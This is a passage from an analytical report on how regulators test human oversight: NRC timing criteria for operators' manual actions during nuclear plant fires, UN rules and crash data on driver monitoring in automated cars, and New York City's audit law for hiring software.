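NUREG-1852 distinguishes two meanings of the claim that an operator "can" do something. An action is feasible if analysis and a demonstration show that operators can complete it in the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, with a high success rate, under somewhat varying conditions. The NRC gives the example of an operator who succeeds in one attempt out of three, which shows that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

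The NRC starts counting the time available at the cue for the action, such as an alarm. It divides the time required into diagnosis time and implementation time. During diagnosis, operators work out that they need to act and decide to do so. Implementation includes fetching tools and instructions, walking to the equipment, operating it and checking that it responded. The whole action may therefore take ten minutes even if turning the valve takes only ten seconds.

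The definition of a reliable action gives no figure for a "high success rate", whereas the sawmill set its rate at 95 per cent. The NRC instead asks for a time margin, which it describes as a substitute for measuring the uncertainties directly. Its reasoning is that if one crew finishes a demonstration with plenty of time to spare, other crews should still finish in time when something goes wrong.

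### The eleven criteria

A company has to consider eleven matters, but most of them may need only a brief justification when the action is simple and there are hours to spare.

| Criterion | What the company should show |
|---|---|
| Time for feasibility | Operators can diagnose the problem and complete the action before harm occurs, even allowing for uncertainty about the deadline |
| Time for reliability | Enough time remains for delays that the demonstration did not include and for differences between crews |
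| Environment | Heat, smoke, radiation, noise, darkness or water will not stop operators from reaching the place, doing the work and getting out |
| Equipment | Operators can reach the equipment, and the fire will not have damaged it or cut off its power |
| Indications | Instruments reveal that the action is necessary, which action to take and whether it worked |
| Communications | Operators can talk to the control room and to each other wherever the action requires it |
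| Portable equipment | Keys, ladders and special tools work, and staff keep them in a fixed place and check that they are there |
| Protective gear | Breathing apparatus and protective clothing are at hand, and operators have trained in them |
| Procedures and training | Written instructions cover the action, and everyone who may have to perform it has practised |
| Staffing | Enough qualified people are available, and none of them has to fight the fire at the same time |
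| Demonstration | An established crew, chosen at random, has completed the action within the time available |

Several of these criteria concern things that could make a capable operator fail. For example, a fire can damage the wiring of a motor-driven valve so that the motor forces the valve too tight for anyone to turn by hand. A fire can also produce several false readings that look normal because they agree with one another. The NRC therefore wants operators to be able to check readings against other instruments or with a colleague on the spot.

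The demonstration combines the other criteria. It should include the diagnosis in the control room, ideally with the plant's training simulator showing the readings a real fire would cause. Operators should start from where they normally work and fetch tools from where they normally keep them. If they would wear breathing apparatus in a fire, they should put it on and speak while wearing it. If valve handles at the plant tend to be stiff, staff should not loosen them beforehand. The company may not choose only from the crews that trained most recently. These instructions make it harder to pass with a staged performance, but the guide doesn't require the demonstration to be unannounced.

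One crew has to perform each action at least once, although a company may argue that one demonstration also covers very similar actions. The NRC expects complex actions to be repeated regularly until all crews have done them, while training and practice can be enough for simple ones. If a crew fails, the company can move the tools closer, add staff or change the route and try again. If the crew still fails, the company should protect the cables instead.

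### A timeline in minutes

The guide includes a worked example in which a fire threatens to open the relief valves on a reactor's cooling system. Open valves would let cooling water escape, so the procedure is to send an operator to pull the fuses that power them. The demonstration takes nine minutes:

- 5 minutes to detect and locate the fire
- 1 minute to assign an operator and hand over the instructions
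- 1 minute to walk to the electrical cabinet
- 1 minute to find and pull the fuses
- 1 minute to report back to the control room

Engineers calculate that 20 minutes are available. The action took 9 minutes in the demonstration, so it is feasible, with a time margin of 11 minutes. Suppose a reviewer also wants the company to allow for the action taking twice as long in a real fire. It would then take 18 minutes, which still leaves 2 minutes, so the action also counts as reliable.

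Pulling the fuses is a preventive action, which operators take as soon as they know where the fire is. In a reactive action, they wait until an instrument shows that the valves have opened. Time is then counted from when the valves open, and the engineers must assume that this happens at the worst possible moment, perhaps while operators are still locating the fire. If there is a reasonable possibility that the fire will reach the equipment before operators take a preventive action, the company should add the time needed to put the equipment right.

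NIRS objected that the clock for manual actions starts too late. It starts at detection, but the cables begin to heat up at ignition. If the cables would fail 29 minutes after ignition and a detector responded after 9, operators would have 20 minutes. If the detector took 15 minutes, operators would have only 14, and the 18 minutes in the example would be too long. The guide partly addresses this by telling engineers to allow for slow detectors and fast fires when they calculate the time available. They may, for instance, assume that the fire destroys everything in the room at once and that detection is late. Timing the crew doesn't show whether the deadline is right, so a reviewer has to check the deadline as carefully as the crew's performance.

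### How six experts arrived at a factor of two

The NRC searched for data on how much longer an action takes in a real fire than in a demonstration, and found almost nothing it could use. In one extreme case, operators needed nearly 90 minutes to demonstrate a complex task that planners had expected to take 30. This is a good reason to time people instead of guessing, but it does not show how much longer the task would take in a real fire.

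The agency turned to the judgement of six experts, who met for two days in April 2004 and two more in May. Five worked for the NRC, among them inspectors, a psychologist and a former plant operator, and the sixth was an independent consultant on fire risk. For each example, they were supposed to write down privately how much time they would add, explain their figures to one another and then revise them. They ran short of time, so they followed the full procedure only for the first example.

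| Example | Time in demonstration | Experts' estimates for a real fire | Multiple of the demonstrated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the fuses before the relief valves open | 9 minutes | At first 10 to 39 minutes; after discussion 18 to 27 | At first 1.1 to 4.3; after discussion 2 to 3 |
| Pull the fuses after the valves have opened | 4.5 minutes (one expert used 11.5) | 12 to 29.5 minutes | 2.1 to 6.6 |
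| Two operators rearrange a cooling system | 24 minutes | 28 to 46 minutes | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| The same, but the fire has already closed three valves | 32 minutes | 43 to 60 minutes | 1.4 to 1.9 |

The experts concluded that making the time available at least twice the demonstrated time would give "high confidence of a low probability of failure". The extra time was meant to cover faulty radios, nervous or less experienced staff, detours and the occasional mistake that an operator has to notice and correct.

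The figures in the table do not all support a factor of two. Every estimate for the second example was higher, although the experts made them in a hurry. For the last example, the NRC describes the increase as roughly 50 to 100 per cent, but the experts' figures work out to 35 to 86 per cent. The experts settled on one factor for all actions partly because they had by then decided to make the demonstrations harder. Operators would have to start from as far away as was reasonable, and the calculation of the time available would have to account for how fires vary. A factor of two is therefore much less convincing if the demonstration was easy.

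Discussion also brought the estimates closer together. In the first example, one expert raised the time to be added from 1 minute to 10, and another lowered it from 30 to 18. They may have been persuaded by good arguments or swayed by their colleagues. The NRC warns that such panels can lose minority views or let one member dominate.

As one illustration of its goal, the panel discussed having 95 per cent confidence that operators would fail no more than once in 100 attempts. The experts understood the intention but considered numerical targets impractical. By the calculation used for the sawmill, demonstrating that target would take 299 successes in a row, and no plant will stage that many fires. The factor of two is based instead on the judgment of six knowledgeable people, who tried to imagine what could go wrong and estimated how long it would take to put right. This is a reasonable way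 to choose a safety margin, but a reviewer cannot tell from it how often operators who meet the margin will fail.

The 2005 proposal included a factor of two, so if an action took 15 minutes in a demonstration, at least 30 had to be available. The NRC also asked for comments on whether the factor should range from two to four, and whether very short actions needed a minimum of perhaps 10 extra minutes. The question about a minimum was sensible because doubling the time for a two-minute action adds only two minutes, and a small delay, such as a locked door, could use that up.

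The industry objected to a single time margin, and in 2007 the NRC made the method more flexible. A company may add time for each uncertainty or show that its estimates are already pessimistic enough. The factor of two remains in an appendix, with a warning that companies do not always have to meet it. This flexibility makes the guide less auditable. If 14 minutes were available for the nine-minute action, two reviewers who applied the factor would both reject it, because the factor requires 18. Under the final guide, one reviewer might accept the five-minute margin and the other might not, though they should still agree on whether the action is feasible.

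### Complaints about the missing benchmark

Both critics and industry representatives complained about the lack of firm thresholds. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, pointed out that the draft criteria of November 2003 specified neither how many operators a plant needed nor what training they should have, and that there was "no benchmark" for judging a demonstration. It also called sending someone into smoke, heat and possibly radiation to work equipment by hand a "suicide mission". The later criteria partly met these objections. They generally rule out actions in places exposed to the fire or where smoke could significantly affect visibility, and they describe the demonstration in detail, but they do not set a number of operators or hours of training.

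Three years later, NEI complained that the draft of NUREG-1852 had no definitive acceptance criteria. It asked, for example, how far from a fire a company had to assume that smoke would travel. The NRC replied that this depended on the plant, and that the guide had to be general enough for many different actions. It added that it had provided this flexibility because the industry had objected to a single margin. NEI had submitted criteria of its own, so it was not necessarily contradicting itself. The NRC rejected those criteria, partly because it found that they contained errors about the timing of equipment failures.

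POGO also wanted every operator to pass the demonstration, within a time set by the NRC, before the agency approved an action. Other commenters said a similar requirement in the draft criteria was too strict. The NRC agreed that crews did not all need to demonstrate an action under all conditions, and argued that the time margin would cover the differences between them. POGO had the better statistical argument, because if only half of a plant's crews could complete an action in time, a crew chosen at random would still have a 50% chance of passing. The margin allows for somewhat slower crews, but not for a crew that misreads the instruments and pulls the wrong fuses. Regular demonstrations by all crews would eventually reveal that problem, but the company can rely on the action in the meantime.

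### Can a crew replace a wall?

NIRS's more basic objection was that crews cannot be tested the way fire barriers are. A laboratory can heat a barrier in a furnace along a standard temperature curve and record when it fails, but nobody can safely reproduce the smoke, fear and confusion of a real fire. NIRS therefore rejected the NRC's claim that, where there were detectors and sprinklers, manual actions gave about as much protection as a one-hour barrier or a 20-foot gap. It quoted an NRC employee, a former operator who had "every reason to believe" that some actions could not be done in the time assumed. NRC staff had also looked at the German fire code for nuclear plants and found no manual actions among its alternatives to physical separation.

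The NRC agreed with part of this. In the 2005 proposal, it accepted that people are not nearly as reliable as a three-hour barrier, so it also insisted on detectors and automatic extinguishing equipment. In its replies on NUREG-1852, it described manual actions as typically less reliable than physical protection. NIRS was right that the NRC had no common scale for comparing a crew with a barrier. But Thermo-Lag had also been tested and qualified, and plants relied on it for years before the NRC discovered flaws in that process. A furnace test is easier to audit than a fire drill, but auditors still have to check that the laboratory did it properly.

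NIRS also worried about plants that depended on many manual actions, because the NRC had not limited how many a plant could use. NIRS cited an NRC inspector's warning that several actions in one area could make a safe shutdown unacceptably unlikely. If a fire requires ten independent actions, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. The guide tells companies to include linked actions in the same timeline and to have enough staff for all of them, which addresses delays but not the greater chance that at least one action fails when there are more of them.

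NIRS wanted the NRC to keep reviewing exemptions case by case so that outsiders could examine and challenge a company's safety analysis. NIRS got much of what it had asked for when the NRC withdrew the rule, but the NRC said it did so because the rule would not reduce the number of exemption requests.

### Did the NRC ask too much of operators?

The companies thought the NRC was demanding too much. In their comments on the draft guide, owners of boiling-water reactors called the need for manual actions an "analytical artifact". They meant that engineers conclude someone has to pull a fuse only after assuming an unusually large fire that spreads and that nobody puts out. If the company must also assume difficult conditions and extra delays for the operator, it may have to reject an action that would almost always succeed. The owners and NEI added that the NRC did not ask for as much proof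 when operators had to respond to other accidents.

The NRC answered that the uncertainties "genuinely exist". In most other emergencies, operators work mainly from the control room and the plant is generally undamaged, but a fire may have destroyed both sets of safety equipment, so the manual action has to succeed. NEI also argued that training and licensing already ensure operators are competent. The NRC replied that people still vary. Both of the NRC's replies are persuasive.

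The companies' point about piling one cautious assumption on another is stronger, and the NRC made some allowance for it. A company that has calculated a very pessimistic deadline, or staged a very realistic demonstration, may need little or no extra margin. The agency also replaced the draft's mandatory wording with words such as "should" and "consider". This suited a guide that was not legally binding, but it left more to reviewers' judgment.

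### A known cue, a known action and a known deadline

The method works because engineers can settle three things before the fire starts: the cue, the right action and the deadline. The cue is the fire itself or a particular instrument reading. The action is written down, and the operators have practised it. Engineers set the deadline by calculating how long the reactor will stay safe if nobody acts. The crew then only has to recognise the cue and complete the action before the deadline.

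At Browns Ferry, the operators had no such plan. They tried whatever still worked and rigged wiring that no procedure described. Even with NUREG-1852, an inspector in 1974 could not have determined whether they would succeed, because nobody had yet specified what they would have to do. Under the guide, training should prepare operators for surprises, but an inspector cannot use the timeline to measure whether they would find the right response to one.

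The NRC also recognises that its method may be unable to show that even a planned action is reliable if operators have a few tens of minutes at most, the task is complicated and the fire is hard to put out. The companies then have to either protect the cables or use a risk assessment that estimates the probability of human error.

The method would suit some forms of AI oversight. If an overseer must stop a machine when an alarm sounds, an auditor can time the response and compare it with how long the machine takes to cause harm. The reaction-time clause in the draft European standard on AI oversight lends itself to this comparison. The method would be harder to apply to a recruiter who checks a program's ranking of job applicants. No alarm sounds when the ranking is wrong, so the auditor has no cue to start timing. The recruiter may also agree with the program within seconds, which would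 score well on speed even if the recruiter had missed a mistake. To test whether the recruiter notices mistakes, an auditor would first have to know which rankings are wrong.

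## Cars: how type-approval rules test whether the driver is paying attention

A nuclear operator's response time is measured from a cue, such as an alarm. Some automated cars drive themselves and give a similar cue when they reach their limits, signalling the driver to take over. Others steer and brake but leave the driver to notice, often without any signal, that the car is about to make a mistake. United Nations regulations for both kinds of car include pass-or-fail tests of the driver, with limits in seconds. The tests depend on what sensors can detect, mainly hands, eyes and movement. Crash investigations and experiments have found drivers who met such criteria and still did not react to a hazard straight ahead.

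### Type approval and two kinds of automated car

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a new model. The manufacturer gives a national authority a sample vehicle and design documents, and the authority checks them against the regulations. Governments negotiate many of these regulations at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and countries that apply a UN regulation generally accept one another's approvals. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates problems once the cars are on the road.

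UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, which steer, accelerate and brake continuously while the driver supervises. These systems are level 2 on the automation scale of the engineering association SAE, and the driver remains responsible. At levels 3 to 5, the car can handle every situation reasonably expected within its design conditions, so the driver may stop watching the road.

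UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 system. On motorway-type roads, the system drives in place of the driver, according to *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. In 2022, governments raised the system's maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed it to change lanes, according to *UN R157* (2022), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

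### Regulation 157: is the driver available?

A driver who uses automated lane keeping may watch a film on the car's screen but has to stay ready to take over. The car therefore checks that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand.

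A driver counts as available only if the car has detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, using one of the driver's controls, or deliberately moving the head or body. If the car cannot find two signs, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. The manufacturer chooses the signs and must justify them with documented evidence.

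These criteria establish that somebody is present and awake, which is about all a regulator needs to know while the car is driving itself. The regulation requires more when the driver takes back control. If the driver responds to a takeover request just by taking hold of the wheel, the car may hand over control only after confirming that the driver is attentive. It can check that the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task.

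The car keeps driving during a takeover request. UNECE requires it to shut off whatever the driver was watching on the built-in displays, but it cannot shut off a phone. Within four seconds, the car must make the request more insistent and add a vibration or another signal the driver can feel. If the driver does not take over, the car waits at least ten seconds before beginning a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once.

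For foreseeable events, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue a takeover request early enough to stop even if nobody responds. At 130 km/h it covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and then needs about 160 metres to brake, so it must issue the request at least 520 metres before the motorway ends. An assessor can measure this distance on a test track without knowing anything about the driver. For unexpected events, the car issues the request as soon as it detects the problem, and it must brake or steer by itself if a collision is imminent.

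The regulation does not specify what share of drivers must respond within the ten seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. By the time the slowest responded, the car would already have been stopping. Stopping is much safer than crashing, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is also a hazard. Regulation 157 depends less on the person than the nuclear guide does, because the car can carry out its fallback alone.

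### Regulation 171: hands on the wheel and eyes on the road

A level 2 car has no such margin, because the driver is supposed to catch its mistakes as they happen. Regulation 171 therefore requires continuous monitoring for driver disengagement, which it defines as "the system's determination of the driver's current inability" to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. Read literally, this definition does not count a driver as disengaged if the sensors miss their inattention.

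The more specific criteria concern hands and eyes. A driver is "motorically" disengaged after taking their hands off the wheel, and visually disengaged when their gaze or head points away from any area that matters for driving at that moment. The manufacturer lists those areas in its documents, but may not include the dashboard. At speeds above 10 km/h, the original 2024 text allows at most the following delays:

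| Latest response by the car | Eyes away from the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
| Alert telling the driver to take control immediately | 13 seconds | – |
| Car starts to bring itself to a safe stop | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

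Manufacturers may skip stages or start at a later one. If the car has to begin such a stop more than once, it must disable the system for the rest of the drive.

Two assessors with a stopwatch should agree on whether a car meets these limits, but the limits are generous. At 130 km/h, a car travels 180 metres in five seconds and 650 metres in 18 seconds. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, by the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group in Brussels, cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. A driver can also end a period of visual disengagement by looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds. Someone who looked away for 4.8 seconds out of every five could therefore avoid the basic five-second warning while watching the road only 4 per cent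 of the time. Manufacturers must counter repeated glances of this kind but can choose how.

The regulation's wording shows which parts an assessor can test. UNECE explains that it uses "the system shall" for requirements a car must always meet, including in tests, and "shall aim to" for those that circumstances may prevent it from meeting. It uses "shall be designed to" where assessors can check the design more readily than the performance. The warning times use plain "shall", but the system "shall be designed to" ensure that the driver remains engaged. Assessors can therefore test whether the warnings come on time, but they judge whether the system keeps the driver engaged mainly by checking its design.

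### The amendments of 2025 and 2026

According to the United Nations (2025), amendments that took effect in September 2025 changed what drivers have to do. GlobalAutoRegs says the amendments are meant to regulate systems that start manoeuvres by themselves or omit requests for drivers to put their hands on the wheel.

In June 2026 governments adopted a further series of amendments (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*). The proposal covers manoeuvres that the car starts itself on ordinary roads and while the driver's hands are off the wheel. It also strengthens the monitoring of driver disengagement and requires manufacturers to report safety-critical occurrences to the authorities (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026). According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), cars may start such manoeuvres hands-off on motorways and hands-on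 everywhere else.

A separate proposal would allow hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like roads". The UN working party on automated vehicles sent this proposal to a vote in November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these roads must have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between the two directions, and no intersections or crossings at road level. Anyone can check a road against these criteria. But once drivers no longer have to keep their hands on the wheel, checking whether they are paying attention depends mainly on a camera that tracks their eyes.

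### The Autopilot crashes

Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system that for years checked attention mainly by whether the driver's hands were on the steering wheel. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles parked at the scene of earlier accidents. The agency's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 such crashes. In the crashes with video, an attentive driver would have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact.

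Eleven of the cars recorded more detailed data. All eleven detected hands on the wheel before the crash, yet none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before impact, and four gave none after the driver last switched on Autopilot. NHTSA also had detailed logs for 43 crashes of other kinds, and in 37 of them the driver's hands were on the wheel in the final second.

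The agency later reviewed 956 reported crashes. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path in 211 of them, and 14 people died. For 109 crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver:

| Time visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
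| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

NHTSA concluded that these drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement but had not paid enough attention. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that operated in many conditions. Autopilot also resisted drivers who tried to steer and switched off its own steering when they persisted, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. Regulation 171 addresses this by limiting the force needed to override the steering to 50 newtons, roughly what it takes to lift five kilograms.

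The sample contains only crashes, so it does not show how often drivers with their hands on the wheel were attentive. NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate because Tesla received data mostly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. The data do show that drivers can have their hands on the wheel and still not react at all.

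They also allow a rough check of the UN's five-second limit. In 50 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds. If a driver in one of those crashes had looked away just as the hazard appeared, the car would have hit it before Regulation 171 required any warning about looking away.

### The recall and what NHTSA has found since

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, every one it had equipped with Autopilot. The company acknowledged that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and sent out a software update with more alerts and checks. By January 2026 it had updated 98.8 per cent of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure is easy to audit, but it doesn't measure whether drivers became more attentive.

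NHTSA doubted the remedy within months. In April 2024 it opened a second investigation, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after identifying 20 crashes in updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The agency also compared updated and older cars with the cabin camera covered and could not find a difference in when the warnings began, as PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports.

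Another investigation covers Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also needs a supervising driver. In crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, the system had not detected that glare, fog or similar conditions were impairing its cameras, or had alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In March 2026 the agency moved this investigation to the stage that usually precedes a recall and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). A late alert is a failure of the car, however attentive the driver is. Under NUREG-1852, the time available would start at the alert, so drivers who were alerted late would have had almost none.

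### Drivers who looked at the hazard and hit it

The Autopilot crashes do not show whether cameras that follow the eyes would have solved the problem. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test-track study of this question. Seventy-six people supervised a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not react. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

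*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed how these drivers reacted. Requiring them to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to their response, and some crashed without ever touching the wheel. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to avoid the object crashed. They apparently saw the object and expected the car to avoid it, which cameras and steering sensors don't measure.

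Half an hour of nearly perfect driving followed by one surprise is an extreme test. Drivers whose cars make small mistakes every day may stay warier, so the 28 per cent is not an estimate of the crash rate on public roads. The result still shows that watching the road is not enough. This combination of car and driver would have fallen well short of the sawmill's rule, which required people to succeed on 95 per cent of occasions.

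Drivers can also learn to satisfy a monitor. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, reported on 14 people who used Autopilot for a month. They drove more than 12,000 miles and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, so an audit that measured only response times would have rated them highly. With experience, they got better at preventing the warnings from escalating.

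### Ratings by the insurers' institute

IIHS published its first ratings of safeguards for level 2 systems in March 2024. Its criteria are stricter than the UN warning times in some respects. For a good rating, a car must monitor where the driver is looking and whether their hands are on the wheel or ready to grab it. It must give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds of the driver's attention lapsing. Within 20 seconds, it must add a third kind or start to slow down. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car should stop, call for help and lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

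IIHS also wants the driver to start or confirm every lane change, and says the system should not work if the seat belt is unfastened or automatic emergency braking is switched off. IIHS engineers tested each system on the road, in part by covering the camera and taking their hands off the wheel.

IIHS rated 14 systems and gave none a good rating. Lexus's Teammate was rated acceptable, one system each from General Motors and Nissan was rated marginal, and the other 11 were rated poor, including pre-recall versions of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. No system met every requirement for monitoring the driver.

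The ratings show that systems requiring a supervising driver may check on that driver very differently. IIHS tested whether cars detect and respond to a driver who looks away or lets go of the wheel, but not whether drivers of the better-rated cars notice hazards sooner. A good rating therefore still rests on the assumption that the position of a driver's eyes and hands indicates attention. IIHS and UNECE also disagree about who should start a lane change. IIHS gives credit for making the driver confirm it, while the recent UN amendments let some cars start one on their own.

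### Why regulators accept the signals anyway

UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to Regulation 171 that monitoring systems detect physical signs of disengagement and cannot currently assess "cognitive disengagement" directly. It also says that the better a driver-assistance system works, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it.

There is still a reasonable case for using the signals. A driver looking at a phone cannot see the road, so a camera that catches this prevents some crashes even if it misses a driver who is daydreaming. Driver monitoring is also only one of the regulation's safeguards. The authority audits the manufacturer's documents and has the car tested on a track and on public roads, and the manufacturer has to keep monitoring the system after sale.

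The monitoring signals are much weaker evidence that the driver will make up for the car's shortcomings than that the driver needs a warning. A camera can show that a driver is looking away, but a driver who is looking ahead may not notice the car running a red light. The regulation still relies on the driver to make up for what the car can't do. UNECE accepts that cars may not be able to comply with every country's traffic rules, and says that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this." Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots when it rated the hazard from MCAS.

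ETSC makes a similar objection to hands-off driving and adds that the EU has no central agency to investigate crashes involving these systems. Governments also raised doubts at the UN working party's January 2026 session, as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. China asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions of Regulation 171 were safe enough. The drafting group's chair replied that each new series of amendments added uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies. This explained why the amendments were so frequent but gave no evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring but warned that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car might bring these systems too close to automated driving.

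The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has already applied the regulation to a hands-off system. It approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 after 18 months of assessment, 1.6 million kilometres of European driving and checks against more than 400 requirements. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel if they remain attentive and fully responsible (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). They must also pass a tutorial and a quiz (Popa, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, 2026). Five other EU countries accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests. The assessment has been confidential since Tesla requested confidentiality in 2024, so independent assessors cannot check whether they would reach the same verdict.

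In the United States, NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla drivers asleep or distracted. Some owners fooled the cabin camera with sunglasses, dolls' heads or photographs of themselves. The videos suggest tests that an approval authority could run in an afternoon, although they do not show how common this behaviour is. In September 2026, US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked federal regulators whether the camera works when the driver wears sunglasses or covers the lens. EU member states may vote on approving the driver-assistance system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, as early as 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

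## Hiring and data protection: laws that turn on whether a human was involved

The UN car regulations apply to a car whether or not its driver pays attention, and they include tests for attention. By contrast, some laws on automated decisions, such as New York City's law on hiring software and Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), apply only if a program decides alone or carries a certain weight in the decision. A company can avoid these laws by showing that people did enough of the deciding. In both laws, a vague term about human involvement determines whether the company has any duties.

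### New York's three-part test

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. The law applies only if the employer uses the tool's score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

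The city council did not define that phrase. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, published two drafts before it settled on a definition in April 2023. Under the final rule, a tool substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
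- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgement

The first draft also covered employers who used the output to "modify" such a conclusion. Without that word, a score that moves an applicant from third to eighth place on a recruiter's list may no longer count.

This is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of "substantially assist". Most people would call a tool's contribution substantial if it supplied a third of an applicant's marks. But if two other criteria also supply a third each, the tool does not outweigh them, and the employer can conclude that the law does not apply. The law would apply if the tool counted for 34 per cent and the other two criteria for 33 per cent each.

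A score's formal weight can also differ greatly from its influence. Suppose an employer marks applicants out of ten, weighting experience at 60 per cent and a program's score at 40 per cent. The applicants have similar careers and all get 8 or 9 for experience, but the program's scores range from 1 to 10. Experience can change an applicant's total by at most 0.6 points, while the program's score can change it by 3.6. The program largely determines the ranking, but the employer can point to the weights and say that experience matters more.

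Many recruiters use no formal weights. They glance at the score, read the application and form an impression, and even they may not know whether the score or the application mattered more. An employer can also avoid the law by having people set all of the tool's inputs and their relative importance by hand, because the technical definition only covers tools for which a computer chose at least some of these.

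However, a tool is not exempt just because a human makes the final decision. In the city's own example, an employer that uses software only to screen applications at an early stage still needs the audit.

Local Law 144 prescribes a precise calculation for the employers it covers. The auditor works out what share of each sex and racial or ethnic group the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 44 per cent of Black applicants and 52 per cent of white applicants, the impact ratio is about 0.85. Two auditors with the same data should get the same result, although *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave them to decide how to access the tool and interpret the evidence. The law sets no minimum ratio. US employment regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but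 an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 under Local Law 144 and keep using the tool.

### 391 employers, 18 audit reports

*Null Compliance* (2024), by researchers from Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, examined what employers published. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers, which turned up two reports the students had missed.

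| | Employers checked | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The data do not show how many of the 95 per cent of employers without a report broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might also be waiting for an auditor, or have put the report where a student could not find it in half an hour. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others have broken the law.

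The study's sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. Because the students did not apply for jobs, they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), later looked for every public report and had found 44 by early November 2024. Publication had grown, but 44 is still few for a city of New York's size.

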